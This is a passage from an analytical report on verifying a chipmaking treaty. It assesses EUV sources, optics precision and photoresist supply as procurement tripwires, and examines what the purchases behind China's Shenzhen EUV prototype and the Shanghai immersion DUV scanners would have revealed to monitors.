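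All of this looks more like a source for inspection than one for printing chips. *High Brightness EUV Light Source for Actinic Inspection & Microscopy* (Choi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2011) puts the requirement for volume production at over 200 watts at the intermediate focus, while mask inspection needs little total power but a brightness of 30 to more than 100 in the same units. Langdao would meet or nearly meet the brightness requirement but falls far short of the power requirement. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports a similar comparison by Ahn, who said that the South Korean firm Esol, which makes EUV sources for inspection systems, could truthfully announce that it had developed a source and printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for commercial production.

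Ahn and Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, also questioned the motives for publicity. Ahn thinks such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its export restrictions are pointless. He recalled an earlier Chinese claim about a DUV scanner and said he has yet to hear of the machine being mass-produced. Kim said that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, and that a prototype can attract funding long before it is useful. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main unsolved engineering problems.

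These are strong reasons to doubt that Langdao will soon supply a commercial fab, but weaker reasons for a treaty's monitors to relax. ASML's 250-watt source supported 125 wafers an hour, so if throughput scales with power, 15 watts at the intermediate focus would support about 7.5 wafers an hour, and 6 watts about 3. Under the assumptions used earlier to illustrate a scanner's yearly output, that is about 49,000 or 20,000 AI chips a year. Both figures are optimistic, because they assume mirrors as good as Zeiss's and a source that runs for thousands of hours. But Ahn himself said in April that a one-off demonstration of a Chinese EUV system was possible, according to The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), and a hidden project needs a machine that is better than a demonstration but not as good as a commercial product.

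王动 argues that Langdao could move fast because a domestic supply chain already existed. The essay lists collectors and mirror coatings from the Changchun optics institute, vacuum systems from KYKY and dry pumps from SKY as parts a Chinese source maker can buy off the shelf, though it does not show that Langdao bought each of them. It also describes the prototype as the first time a Chinese firm has made the laser, droplets, collector, vacuum and controls all work together. If that is right, a hidden project could order an entire low-power source from a company in Shanghai, and the sale would not go through customs.

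### Errors smaller than an atom

A projection lens or mirror has to send light from each point on the mask to a single point on the wafer. If part of a surface is slightly too high, light that hits that spot arrives out of step with the rest. Under an old rule of optics, an image is nearly as sharp as physics allows if the average error in the light's path, across the whole system, stays below a fourteenth of the wavelength.

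The same bump does more harm on a mirror than on a lens. A one-nanometre bump on a lens of fused silica, the very pure glass in DUV machines, changes the path of 193-nanometre light by about 0.56 nanometres. On a mirror the light covers the height of the bump twice, on the way in and on the way out, so the change is 2 nanometres. If the errors on different surfaces are independent, the total grows with the square root of the number of surfaces, which gives

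allowed error per surface = (wavelength ÷ 14) ÷ (path change per nanometre × √number of surfaces)

| | DUV lens | EUV mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength (nm) | 193 | 13.5 |
| Allowed error in total (nm) | 13.8 | 0.96 |
| Number of surfaces (assumed for the lens) | 50 | 6 |
| Path change per nm of surface error | 0.56 | 2 |
| Allowed error per surface (nm) | 3.5 | 0.2 |

The EUV figure is slightly less than the distance between neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal. Chipmakers want errors several times smaller in both cases, because they print close to the optics' resolution limit. A firm that can polish DUV lenses would still have to reduce its surface errors by a factor of almost 20 to make EUV mirrors.

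Fine roughness on a mirror also scatters light, which lowers the image's contrast. A mirror with 0.2 nanometres of roughness scatters about 3.5% of the EUV light that hits it, but would scatter less than 0.02% of 193-nanometre light.

The builder also has to hold the optics in place. If a mirror one metre from the wafer tilts by half a billionth of a radian, the image moves by a nanometre. Sensors must detect such movements and motors must correct them while the machine prints. All About Industries treats reported tests of an interferometer for positioning EUV optics as a significant step for Huawei, but warns that integrating and adjusting the components of an EUV system can take months.

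EUV mirrors need a coating of 40 or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair about 7 nanometres thick. Even with this coating, each mirror reflects only about two-thirds of the light, so about 2% is left after ten mirrors. The coating sits on a glass or glass-ceramic that hardly expands as it warms. Corning of the United States and Schott of Germany make such materials, but telescope builders buy them too, so an order for a large blank is only a modest clue to a hidden lithography machine.

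### Zeiss and the Chinese optics makers

Optics are probably the most valuable part of a scanner. 王动 cites two estimates by Chinese brokers. One puts the projection lens at 33% of a machine's value, the light source at 20% and the stage at 15%. The other puts the whole optical system at 24%, the light source at 15% and a pair of stages at 12%.

Zeiss makes all of ASML's EUV mirrors, including the collector. It says it supplies lithography optics only to ASML, so a Chinese builder cannot order a new Zeiss lens. Techzine takes the reported use of Zeiss lenses in a Chinese immersion machine as evidence that the technological gap is still large in the most complex components.

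The Next Web, drawing on the Financial Times, describes Huawei as coordinating China's effort to build its own chipmaking machines and funding the firms involved. Hubble and the Huawei-backed fund Shenzhen Yuanzhi Xinghuo have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which the crystal maker Castech spun off in 2022 to make ultra-precision optics. TrendForce's summary doesn't mention Zhiqi delivering a projection lens, so the investment is better evidence that Huawei sees a gap in optics than that anyone has closed it.

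Castech, a company listed in Shenzhen, is a leading producer of optical crystals for lasers and has named both ASML and Huawei as customers. Chinese imports of laser crystals would therefore be a poor tripwire, since a Western scanner maker has been buying them from China. Castech's success doesn't automatically carry over to lenses, because growing and cutting a good crystal a few centimetres long takes different skills from polishing a lens as wide as a dinner plate to within a few nanometres.

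The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics (CIOMP), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has the longest experience. Asia Times cites Chinese media that named it as the developer of the optics for an EUV machine Huawei was said to be testing in Dongguan, but no primary source has confirmed that test. A post by tokenanalyst in the Sinodefence Forum's *Chinese semiconductor thread II* credits the institute with its own machines for magnetorheological polishing, in which a magnetic field stiffens a fluid so that it removes material from one small area at a time. An anonymous repost is weak evidence, but the claim is worth checking because a polishing machine is one of the few things a lens maker might still have to buy abroad. CIOMP would also need instruments that can measure errors smaller than the ones it wants to remove, and there is less evidence about where it gets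 those.

### Which orders still give a warning

Applying the tests of necessity, visibility and specificity to each purchase gives a rather discouraging picture:

| Purchase | Still needed from abroad? | Would outsiders see it? | Does it point to lithography? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New 193-nm laser for an immersion machine | Probably, for now | Yes, if Cymer or Gigaphoton reports it | Yes |
| Replacement laser chamber | Yes, while the laser is foreign | Partly, because unauthorised vendors also sell parts | Yes, but with many lawful buyers |
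| High-power carbon dioxide laser for EUV | Only on ASML's route | Yes | Yes |
| One-kilowatt solid-state laser | Probably not | Rarely | No |
| Immersion projection lens | Probably, at high quality | No, because used lenses change hands inside China | Yes |
| EUV mirror or collector | No foreign firm will sell one | No | Yes |
| Polishing and measuring machines | Uncertain | Partly | Weakly |

The new immersion laser comes closest to passing all three tests. It has two main foreign makers, few uses outside lithography and a Chinese substitute that nobody has publicly shown to be good enough. The EUV collector would be an even better tripwire if it were sold on the open market. It has no use outside an EUV source, and it needs regular replacement because tin from the plasma gradually ruins its surface. But Zeiss supplies it only for ASML's machines, and a Chinese project has had to rely on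 domestic collectors from the start.

Optics will probably be the last part of an immersion scanner that Chinese firms learn to make as well as foreign firms do. Chinese suppliers have a laser that at least some scanners use, and they claim to have working stages, but a builder with strong state support apparently still prefers second-hand German lenses. Lens making also improves slowly, because polishers have to repeatedly measure and correct their work, and much of the skill belongs to people who have done it for decades.

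A project may still need foreign laser parts after it has bought its last foreign lens. Suppose it has three immersion scanners with used Zeiss lenses and foreign lasers, and each laser needs two new chambers a year. Over five years, it orders 30 chambers and no lenses. If each chamber order has a 2% chance of setting off an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 45%. If the project uses its scanners a tenth as much, it needs only about three chambers, and the chance falls to 6%. Once RSLaser can supply a laser with a narrow enough spectrum, the project no longer needs foreign chambers and the chance falls to zero, even if all its lenses are from Zeiss.

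## Photoresists

Even a project that builds its scanner entirely from domestic parts and used lenses has to coat its wafers with fresh photoresist for every layer it prints. Chinese firms make a fair amount of resist for older chips but very little for immersion DUV, and none mass-produces resist for EUV.

### How light makes the coating soluble

A coating tool drops a little liquid resist onto a spinning wafer, which spreads it into a thin, even film. Murashige (2023), in *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, an industry study from the Japanese bank Mizuho, lists the main ingredients as a base polymer, a photoacid generator, a solvent and a sensitizer. In most advanced resists, the polymer carries chemical groups that stop it from dissolving in the developer liquid. Printing removes them in three steps:

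1. Light splits some of the photoacid generator molecules, and each releases an acid.
2. The factory heats the wafer, and the acid cuts the protective groups off the polymer. The reaction doesn't use up the acid, so one acid molecule can remove many groups.
3. The developer dissolves the exposed areas and leaves the rest.

The second step, called chemical amplification, lets a small amount of light cause a large change. But the acid drifts sideways during heating, which blurs the edges of the pattern. Resist makers have to balance resolution, smooth edges and sensitivity to light, because improving one usually worsens another.

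These steps apply to a positive resist. A negative resist hardens where light hits it, so the developer removes the unexposed areas instead. Murashige writes that the industry mostly uses positive resists because negative ones tend to swell during development.

### Grades for 248, 193 and 13.5 nanometres

Each wavelength of light needs a photoresist with a different chemistry. KrF resist, for krypton fluoride lasers at 248 nanometres, uses a polymer full of benzene rings. These rings absorb so much 193-nanometre light that little would reach the bottom of the film, so ArF resist, for argon fluoride lasers, needs a different polymer. ArF resist for immersion machines must also not leak its ingredients into the water under the lens. Older machines use g-line and i-line resists, which respond to light from mercury lamps.

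The resist maker Red Avenue (彤程新材) gives the usual range of each grade in its *2025年半年度报告* (2025): KrF down to about 90 nanometres, dry ArF from 90 to 65, and immersion ArF from 45 to 7 with repeated exposures. A factory needs several grades for one chip, but the mix changes as chips become more advanced. The Chinese broker Founder Securities estimates in *光刻材料全链条国产提速 高端品进入规模化交付新阶段* (2026) that a 7-nanometre process can have more than 35 immersion ArF layers.

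In EUV resist, light triggers the photoacid generator indirectly. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a 193-nanometre one, enough to knock electrons out of the polymer, and those electrons activate the photoacid generator. The same dose of energy therefore contains about a fourteenth as many photons, and random gaps between them can break a line in the printed pattern. Some newer EUV resists contain metal oxides, which absorb more of the light. Lam Research has developed a dry version that a tool deposits on the wafer from vapour.

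### Why replacement takes so long

Traces of metal or another chemical can ruin a chip, so resist makers need very pure ingredients. For one advanced type of EUV resist, Murashige reports that suppliers need a separate reaction vessel for each ingredient they synthesise. Batches also have to be consistent, because a fab sets its exposure and heating for a particular resist, and a slightly different batch would change the width of every line.

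A resist that works in one fab may fail in another. Memory and processor factories need different formulas, and so do different layers of the same chip. According to Tom's Hardware, each new process generation takes hundreds of test cycles between the supplier and the chipmaker, and shipping samples back and forth could add weeks to each cycle for the Japanese supplier JSR. Even changing a solvent can cause delays because chipmakers have procedures for approving process changes, according to TrendForce.

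Founder Securities reports that leading Chinese chipmakers now adjust their processes to suit domestic resists. A hidden project could do the same, and with one production line it would need to qualify each resist only once.

### A purchase that has to recur

A builder can stockpile pumps or buy a lens years before using it, but photoresist slowly changes in the bottle. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, cited in TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025), puts the shelf life of high-end resist at three to six months. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times puts it at six to twelve months. Both conclude that large stockpiles are unrealistic.

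A project that relied on foreign resist would therefore have to keep ordering it. Suppose each order has a 5% chance of setting off an alert and the project orders as rarely as the shelf life allows:

| Shelf life | Orders in five years | Chance of at least one alert |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 | 64% |
| 6 months | 10 | 40% |
| 12 months | 5 | 23% |

Reusing one good cover story would lower these chances. The shelf life is also the period for which the supplier guarantees performance, so a project could use older resist if it retested the bottles and adjusted its exposures. It could also stockpile the dry polymer and photoacid generator, which probably keep much longer than the mixed liquid, and mix the resist itself.

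Resist orders also come late. An order for a lens or laser may reveal a scanner while engineers are still building it, but regular resist orders are evidence that a machine is already printing. They would be of little use to a treaty body trying to stop construction, but more useful for finding a machine whose parts no one had detected.

### A few litres among thousands of tonnes

The amount a line uses is easy to estimate:

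resist per month = wafers per month × exposed layers × volume per layer

This estimate assumes that each layer on a wafer uses 2 millilitres of photoresist, including what spins off the edge, and that the resist has a density of one kilogram per litre. A trial line processes 200 wafers a month and a production fab 30,000. An immersion process has 35 ArF layers and an EUV process has 20 EUV layers, not counting layers that use other grades of resist.

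China imported just over 8,900 tonnes of photoresist from Japan between January and May 2026, an average of about 1,785 tonnes a month, according to Chinese customs figures given in *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (石燕红, 2026).

| Line | Resist per month (litres) | Share of monthly imports from Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, EUV | 8 | 0.0004% |
| Trial, immersion DUV | 14 | 0.0008% |
| Production, EUV | 1,200 | 0.07% |
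| Production, immersion DUV | 2,100 | 0.12% |

Neither the trial line nor the production fab would stand out in the import totals. Imports rose by 463 tonnes between February and March, the amount 220 of these immersion fabs would use. This would hold even if the volume assumption were wrong by a factor of three. The totals are large partly because they include resist for display panels and cheaper chips. Murashige's figures for Japanese exports to China, about 16,000 tonnes a year, come from a customs category for photographic chemicals in general.

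Sellers' records would reveal much more. A fab that bought 2 tonnes of immersion ArF resist a month would be one of its supplier's larger customers, and the supplier would probably have sent engineers to help tune the process. But a trial line's 14 litres could pass as samples for a declared fab testing a new supplier.

### Japanese suppliers and Chinese shares

Four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm, hold over 70% of the world photoresist market, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026). Only the first three mass-produce EUV resist. TrendForce's earlier article puts Japan's share of EUV resist at 95%.

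Estimates of the Chinese share agree on ArF but differ widely on KrF. Founder Securities takes its figures from the China Electronics Materials Industry Association:

| Grade | Industry association | Other recent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 20–25% | Over 30% (石燕红) |
| KrF | About 3% | Over 15% in 2025 (石燕红); under 1% (TrendForce) |
| ArF | Under 1% | Under 1% (TrendForce) |
| EUV | Not given | Still in research (TrendForce) |

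James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, also gives under 1% for immersion ArF.

Company revenues offer a rough check. 石燕红 puts the Chinese market for all grades at $771 million in 2024, or about 5.6 billion yuan. If that market grew by 15% in 2025 and KrF resist made up a third of it, Chinese firms would have needed about 320 million yuan of KrF sales to reach a 15% share. Red Avenue sold 290 million yuan of semiconductor resist of all grades in the first nine months of 2025, more than any other Chinese firm, according to 吴文吉 and 翟一梦 (2026), analysts at China Post Securities. A 15% share is possible only if KrF made up much of those sales or other firms also sold a lot of it. The association's 3% share, which would mean sales of about 64 million yuan, may be out of date.

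Nata Opto-electronic is the other well-known Chinese supplier of ArF resists. Six of its ArF resists had passed customers' tests by the end of 2025, but its resist revenue that year was only a little over 20 million yuan (赵, 2026, *前驱体与电子特气基本盘稳健，ArF光刻胶产业化进程加快*). If ArF is just under 40% of the market, that revenue is about 0.8% of Chinese ArF sales, which fits the "under 1%" estimates for 2025 fairly well.

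That figure may soon be out of date. Red Avenue reported in a filing excerpted in 中国证券报 (2026) that its ArF sales grew by nearly 300% in the first half of 2026 and that it now supplies several ArF resists in stable batches. The excerpt doesn't include a sales figure for ArF, and sales could still be small after a nearly fourfold rise if they started from a small base.

Dinglong, a chemicals company in Hubei, is expanding fastest. Its plant, which can make 300 tonnes of KrF and ArF resist a year, began mass production in March 2026 (Tang, 2026). By June, it had delivered hundreds of gallons to two leading fabs, which had ordered almost 1,000 more (环球网, 2026). A thousand gallons is about 3.8 tonnes, just over 1% of the plant's annual capacity, so qualification limits Dinglong's sales much more than production does. A hidden immersion trial line would need about 170 litres a year, which Dinglong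 could make in a few hours.

Huawei's Hubble invested 300 million yuan in Xuzhou B&C in 2021. Some of the company's KrF and ArF products have passed tests at leading chipmakers, and its chairman, Fu Zhiwei, hopes to mass-produce core materials for more advanced chips within five years. The company makes its own polymers and photoacid generators, and it became a supplier to JSR in 2012.

Most Chinese resist makers still depend on foreign ingredients. Founder Securities writes that China imports most of its raw materials for lithography chemicals. These materials include resins, photosensitive agents and solvents. Dinglong (鼎龙股份) says in its *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026) that its production line covers every stage from chemical synthesis to final mixing, though it may still buy the starting chemicals abroad. Photoacid generators and specialised resins would be the most useful ingredients for monitors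 to track, but a lawful resist maker would buy far more of them than a hidden project would. Solvents would be useless to track, because many industries use them and Japanese resist makers may themselves buy them from China.

### Rumours of a Japanese cut-off

Japan has used resist as leverage before. In 2019 it tightened controls on exports to South Korea, when Samsung depended on three Japanese firms for its most advanced resists (Taipei Times, 2019). Tokyo lifted the restrictions in 2023. By then, South Korea had invested heavily in its own suppliers. 石燕红 writes that these suppliers now offer a fairly complete range of ArF resists but trail Japan by one or two generations in EUV.

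Rumours that Japan had stopped selling resist to China spread in November 2025, during a diplomatic dispute. Some versions named Canon and Nikon, which don't make resist. Asia Business Daily's *The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* treated the halt as fact, but Japan's chief cabinet secretary denied it. TrendForce cites industry sources with a more ordinary explanation, that Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity and limited supplies to smaller Chinese fabs.

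According to a second rumour in July 2026, all four Japanese firms were refusing new ArF and EUV orders from China. 石燕红 rejects it because total imports had held steady through May. That is weak evidence, since the totals don't separate ArF from other grades. If China's ArF lines used 20 tonnes a month, about as much as ten of the immersion fabs in the example, a complete halt would lower total imports by about 1%. Neither the companies' websites nor the Japanese trade press mentioned a halt, which is stronger evidence against the rumour.

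中财网's *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026) claims that Japan has reviewed ArF and EUV photoresist shipments case by case since late 2025, with each review taking up to 90 days. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, Japanese officials would examine every lawful sale, which would help monitors much more than a ban.

China's one confirmed step concerns dichlorosilane, a chipmaking gas, rather than photoresists. In September 2026 it began charging importers deposits of up to 99.2% on Japanese dichlorosilane while it investigates alleged dumping, according to Fortune (2026). Such measures can speed up China's shift to domestic suppliers even if Japan never restricts sales.

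### EUV resist as a warning

EUV resist does well on the three tests because no Chinese firm mass-produces it, few foreign firms do, and it has no use without a source of EUV light. An entry in the export-control list that Japan shares with about 40 other countries covers resists optimised for wavelengths below 15 nanometres, so lawful shipments to China should need a licence. That entry does not cover ordinary ArF resist.

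EUV resist is probably a better tripwire than any part of an EUV machine. Chinese projects cannot buy Zeiss mirrors and may not need a big carbon dioxide laser, so resist may be the only purchase left that is both specific to EUV and recurring. For a hidden immersion scanner, a new foreign laser is a much stronger warning than ArF resist, because declared fabs buy ArF resist by the tonne.

Laboratories can lawfully use EUV resist without owning a scanner, for instance by printing simple test patterns with EUV light from a synchrotron. Suppose 20 Chinese laboratories each buy half a litre a year, 10 litres in all. A trial line that used 8 litres a month would buy 96 litres a year, almost ten times as much, and would be obvious to anyone who saw all the sales. But a team that had just finished its first machine might expose one layer on each of 20 wafers, which takes 40 millilitres, less than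 a tenth of what one laboratory buys in a year.

Such small amounts are also easy to move. Murashige notes that Japanese firms fly their newest resists to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Belgium for testing because those places have EUV machines. A bottle from these shipments could be sent on to China without the maker's knowledge. Lam's dry method would eliminate the bottles, so monitors would have to track the metal compounds that feed the deposition tool instead.

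Chinese work on EUV resist seems to be at an early stage. Beijing introduced its first standard for testing such resists in October 2025, according to TrendForce. Developers without access to an EUV scanner have few ways to test a product under factory conditions, a problem that a hidden scanner would solve.

The project might not need a true EUV resist at first. Early EUV researchers printed with materials adapted from KrF resist, because EUV light sets off almost any photoacid generator. Chinese firms already sell KrF resist and make the polymer for it. Lines printed with an adapted KrF resist would be coarser and rougher than those from a Japanese EUV resist, but good enough to test the optics and stages. The project might not order foreign resist until it tried to print working chips, and would never do so if a Chinese laboratory was by then making a few litres a month of an adequate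 resist.

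## Two Chinese machine programs and what their purchases revealed

Chinese teams have already built an EUV prototype and immersion DUV scanners, so a procurement tripwire can be tested against their purchases. The EUV team worked in secret in Shenzhen, while the immersion scanners come from a group of Shanghai companies that supplies ordinary chipmakers. No treaty limited either program, which matters when judging whether anyone should have raised an alarm.

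### The prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (17 December 2025) reported that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished an EUV prototype early that year. The article relies mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, who said that former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's machines and that the prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. Its builders had failed to match the size of ASML's machine and made theirs many times larger to get more power.

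| | Shenzhen EUV prototype |
|---|---|
| Domestic | Integration of the light with the optics, by the Changchun institute CIOMP; Reuters identifies no other domestic part |
| Foreign and second-hand | Components from older ASML machines; parts from ASML's suppliers |
| Foreign, new or used unknown | Export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon |
| Foreign and certainly new | None identified |
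| Work began | Date unknown; China began a drive to recruit chip experts abroad in 2019 |
| Machine finished | Early 2025 |
| Public learned of it | Unconfirmed reports in March 2025; Reuters in December 2025 |

Part of the second-hand trade was public. Reuters' sources said that international banks regularly auction old chipmaking equipment, and Reuters found listings on Alibaba's auction site for ASML lithography equipment sold in China as recently as October 2025. Such listings do not show who wants a machine's parts, and intermediary companies sometimes hid the final buyer.

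heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* argues that ASML machines are worth little to China without ASML's engineers to install and maintain them. That is a fair point about a factory that has to run day and night. It is a much weaker one about a team that wants to study or reuse the parts. The project has about 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble components from both DUV and EUV machines, and they need no service contract for that.

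The EUV components are the most puzzling item on the list, because ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. DUV parts could have come from the many ASML scanners already in Chinese fabs, but if the graduates really have EUV components from ASML's machines, somebody must have brought them into the country. Few purchases could be more specific to EUV, so these parts are the best candidate for a missed warning in either program.

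A register of complete machines would probably not have caught them, because a worn-out module can leave a scanner while the scanner stays where the register lists it. Baker's idea of having inspectors attend the destruction of scrapped machines would help here only if it also covered scrapped modules.

The Japanese parts are harder to interpret. Two sources, one of them a project insider, told Reuters about export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. The project may not have bought the parts new, because "export-restricted" describes only the rules that apply to them. Neither company sells EUV scanners, so the parts were probably designed for DUV machines and may have come from old ones.

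There is also some doubt about how much of a scanner the team has built. Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) treats the news as being about a prototype light source and calls reliable EUV light a difficult first step. Reuters describes more than a light source, since its sources credit CIOMP with bringing the light into the machine's optical system, but it does not report that the machine has printed a pattern on a wafer. A light source alone would not need projection mirrors or a precise wafer stage, and a project that had not yet bought those would have left fewer traces to find.

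### Most of a year without public confirmation

If "early 2025" means the first three months, Reuters published between eight and a half and eleven and a half months after the builders finished the machine. The delay that matters for a tripwire is longer because it starts when the builders obtained the parts, which must have been before they finished the machine. A warning in December 2025 would have come too late to stop the construction, possibly by years.

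Some of the story had come out in March 2025, when Li, in *China's EUV breakthrough*, relayed reports from two technology sites that Huawei was testing a Chinese EUV system in Dongguan, the city next to Shenzhen. According to Asia Times, Chinese media named Harbin Institute of Technology as the developer of the light source and SMEE as the integrator, and said more than 3,000 researchers were involved. The timing, Huawei's role and CIOMP's work on the optics match what Reuters reported nine months later. The location and the plan for trial production in the third quarter of 2025 do not, since the machine Reuters described was elsewhere and had made no chips by December. The March reports could be a garbled account of the same machine or could describe another one.

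In September 2025 the Financial Times also said that SiCarrier, an equipment maker reportedly linked to Huawei, was investing in EUV under the code name "Mount Everest". The newspaper's sources said the effort was in its early stages, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025).

Few specialists changed their minds. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS published after the prototype was finished, still described EUV systems as "firmly out of reach" for China. It noted that years of rumours about Chinese advances had turned out to be false. Discounting such rumours was reasonable, but it made a roughly accurate report look just like the inaccurate ones.

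ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, but the prototype already existed by then. He may not have known about it, or he may have meant a machine that makes chips in quantity. ASML took from 2001 to 2019 to get from a first working prototype to commercial chips, so he could still be right.

The public record doesn't show what governments knew about the Shenzhen project. In April 2025, Dutch intelligence warned that China was using espionage and recruiting staff from high-tech companies to obtain advanced technology. The warning fits the project well but doesn't mention it. No government announced that it had discovered the laboratory, though an intelligence service could have found it and said nothing.

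Official acknowledgement came later still and remains vague. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026) reports that Yu also said the country still relied on DUV. These remarks do not confirm that a particular machine exists in Shenzhen.

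### Immersion scanners from Shanghai

The immersion program became public in stages. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a scanner from Yuliangsheng. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing such machines. The next day, Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna.

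| | Immersion DUV machines |
|---|---|
| Domestic | Most parts; in SMEE's version reportedly also the laser, from RSLaser |
| Foreign and probably new | Critical components from Japan, not identified |
| Foreign and probably second-hand | Zeiss projection lenses |
| Work began | Date unknown; SMEE announced an immersion scanner in 2023, and Aishengna dates from that August |
| First known test by a chipmaker | September 2025 |
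| Public learned of it | September 2025 (testing); July 2026 (production) |

The imported share seems to have been hard to reduce. In September 2025, most of the components in Yuliangsheng's machine were Chinese, and the company was trying to replace the imported ones. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) gives almost the same description ten months later. The imported parts need not be the same ones, since the builders may have replaced a few and run into trouble with others.

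TrendForce also reports that the delays that slowed production in 2026 were at Chinese suppliers, and nothing in the reports suggests that Japanese firms or officials stopped a delivery. But a Chinese supplier can still depend on a Japanese sensor or bearing. The Next Web writes that China lags in lenses and light sources, two of the dozen or so major component groups in a DUV machine, so the Japanese imports may include lasers.

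"Mass production" overstates the program so far. *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) uses "limited production" instead. The first machines are for validation on production lines, not volume output, according to Tom's Hardware. Chipmakers are trying Yuliangsheng's machine on simpler chips than the AI processors it is ultimately meant for. ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025 (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*). Five machines would be about 4% of that, and 20 would be about 15%.

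The news still came as a surprise. ASML's shares fell about 10% in two days, although the Financial Times had reported the tests at SMIC ten months earlier. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasts the news with a June forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which had expected commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV only around the mid-2030s. A handful of machines under test doesn't refute that forecast. But a hidden project would not need commercial scale, so such forecasts are a poor guide to when a hidden project becomes possible.

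### Five machines, or 12, or 17

The reports disagree about who is building the machines and how many there are. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, gives The Information's production plan and names the company. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), published a day later, says that steps the other reports describe as planned have already happened.

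| Report | Builder | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, 27 July 2026 | Unnamed state-backed firm in Shanghai | About 5 in 2026 and 20 in 2027 |
| The Straits Times, 29 July 2026 | Aishengna | The same figures |
| DIGITIMES, 30 July 2026 | Aishengna | First 5 already delivered |
| TrendForce, 8 September 2026, citing the Financial Times | Yuliangsheng | 12 by the end of 2026 |

Reuters' source said that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, but the Financial Times describes Yuliangsheng as a SiCarrier spinout that builds its own machine with SMEE's support. Huawei's link to SiCarrier is also disputed, since Huawei denies any affiliation. The Next Web concludes that the corporate structure of Chinese lithography has not been established.

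If Aishengna and Yuliangsheng are running one program, the figures may reflect a plan that grew. Five machines delivered by the end of July would leave seven for the remaining five months, which is a plausible increase in pace. The 12 could also include prototypes that the July figure left out. If the programs are separate, the planned total for 2026 is 17. None of the companies has published a delivery count that would show which explanation is correct.

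Outsiders still can't say whether the plan for 2026 was five, 12 or 17 machines, even though the machines go to well-known chipmakers and journalists are following them closely. If an agreement set up a register and China declared 12 machines, the other parties could not tell from public sources whether it had left out five.

### Company records and job advertisements

Aishengna has no website, but corporate records show that it has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital and two shareholders, both state-owned. Corporate and recruitment records together show that it shares a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng.

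Anyone could have looked up the company in the register from August 2023, almost three years before Reuters named it. But a well-funded, state-owned "electronic technology group" could be doing many things. Reuters had a source who knew what the company made, and the records then supported that account and added detail. Discovering the lithography machine by starting from the register would have been much harder.

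Orders inside China can be just as cryptic. All About Industries describes one order for a Chinese lithography machine. Observers guessed that it was a step-and-scan system, which moves the mask and wafer together, only because the model designation contained "SSC".

The secret program also left some open records through its partners. In March 2025, CIOMP advertised on its website for lithography researchers with doctorates, offering "uncapped" salaries. The advertisement was good evidence that the institute was working hard on lithography, but nothing in it pointed to a laboratory in Shenzhen.

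### Taking lenses out of other scanners

Yuliangsheng's machines reportedly contain Zeiss lenses. These most likely came from ASML scanners or were made as spares for them, since Zeiss says it supplies no other scanner maker. If all 12 machines planned for 2026 used such lenses, they would require as many as are in 13% of the immersion scanners China bought from ASML in 2024.

A used lens lets engineers get the stages, laser and software working while a Chinese firm such as Zhiqi learns to make a new one. Reusing lenses could also help a state hide scanners from a register, since it would replace a scanner that has an ASML serial number with one that no foreign company has recorded.

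A scanner without its lens still has its serial number on the frame, so inspectors checking serial numbers would also have to see the machine print to expose the swap. Scanners in storage would be the easiest to strip unnoticed, and there may be plenty of them. The Next Web writes that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion.

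### Did the tripwires fail, or was nobody watching?

Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a prominent China watcher who suggested that the Shenzhen prototype was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. That criticism would be fair if the authorities had been able to see the purchases and had let them pass, but they probably could not see the purchases of most of the parts.

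| Purchase | Who abroad had a duty to notice? | Did a tripwire fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ASML parts resold within China | Nobody | No, there was none |
| Used Zeiss lenses resold within China | Nobody | No, there was none |
| Japanese parts for immersion machines | Probably nobody, if the sale needed no licence | Probably not |
| Nikon and Canon parts for the EUV prototype | Japanese officials, if the parts were new | Possibly |
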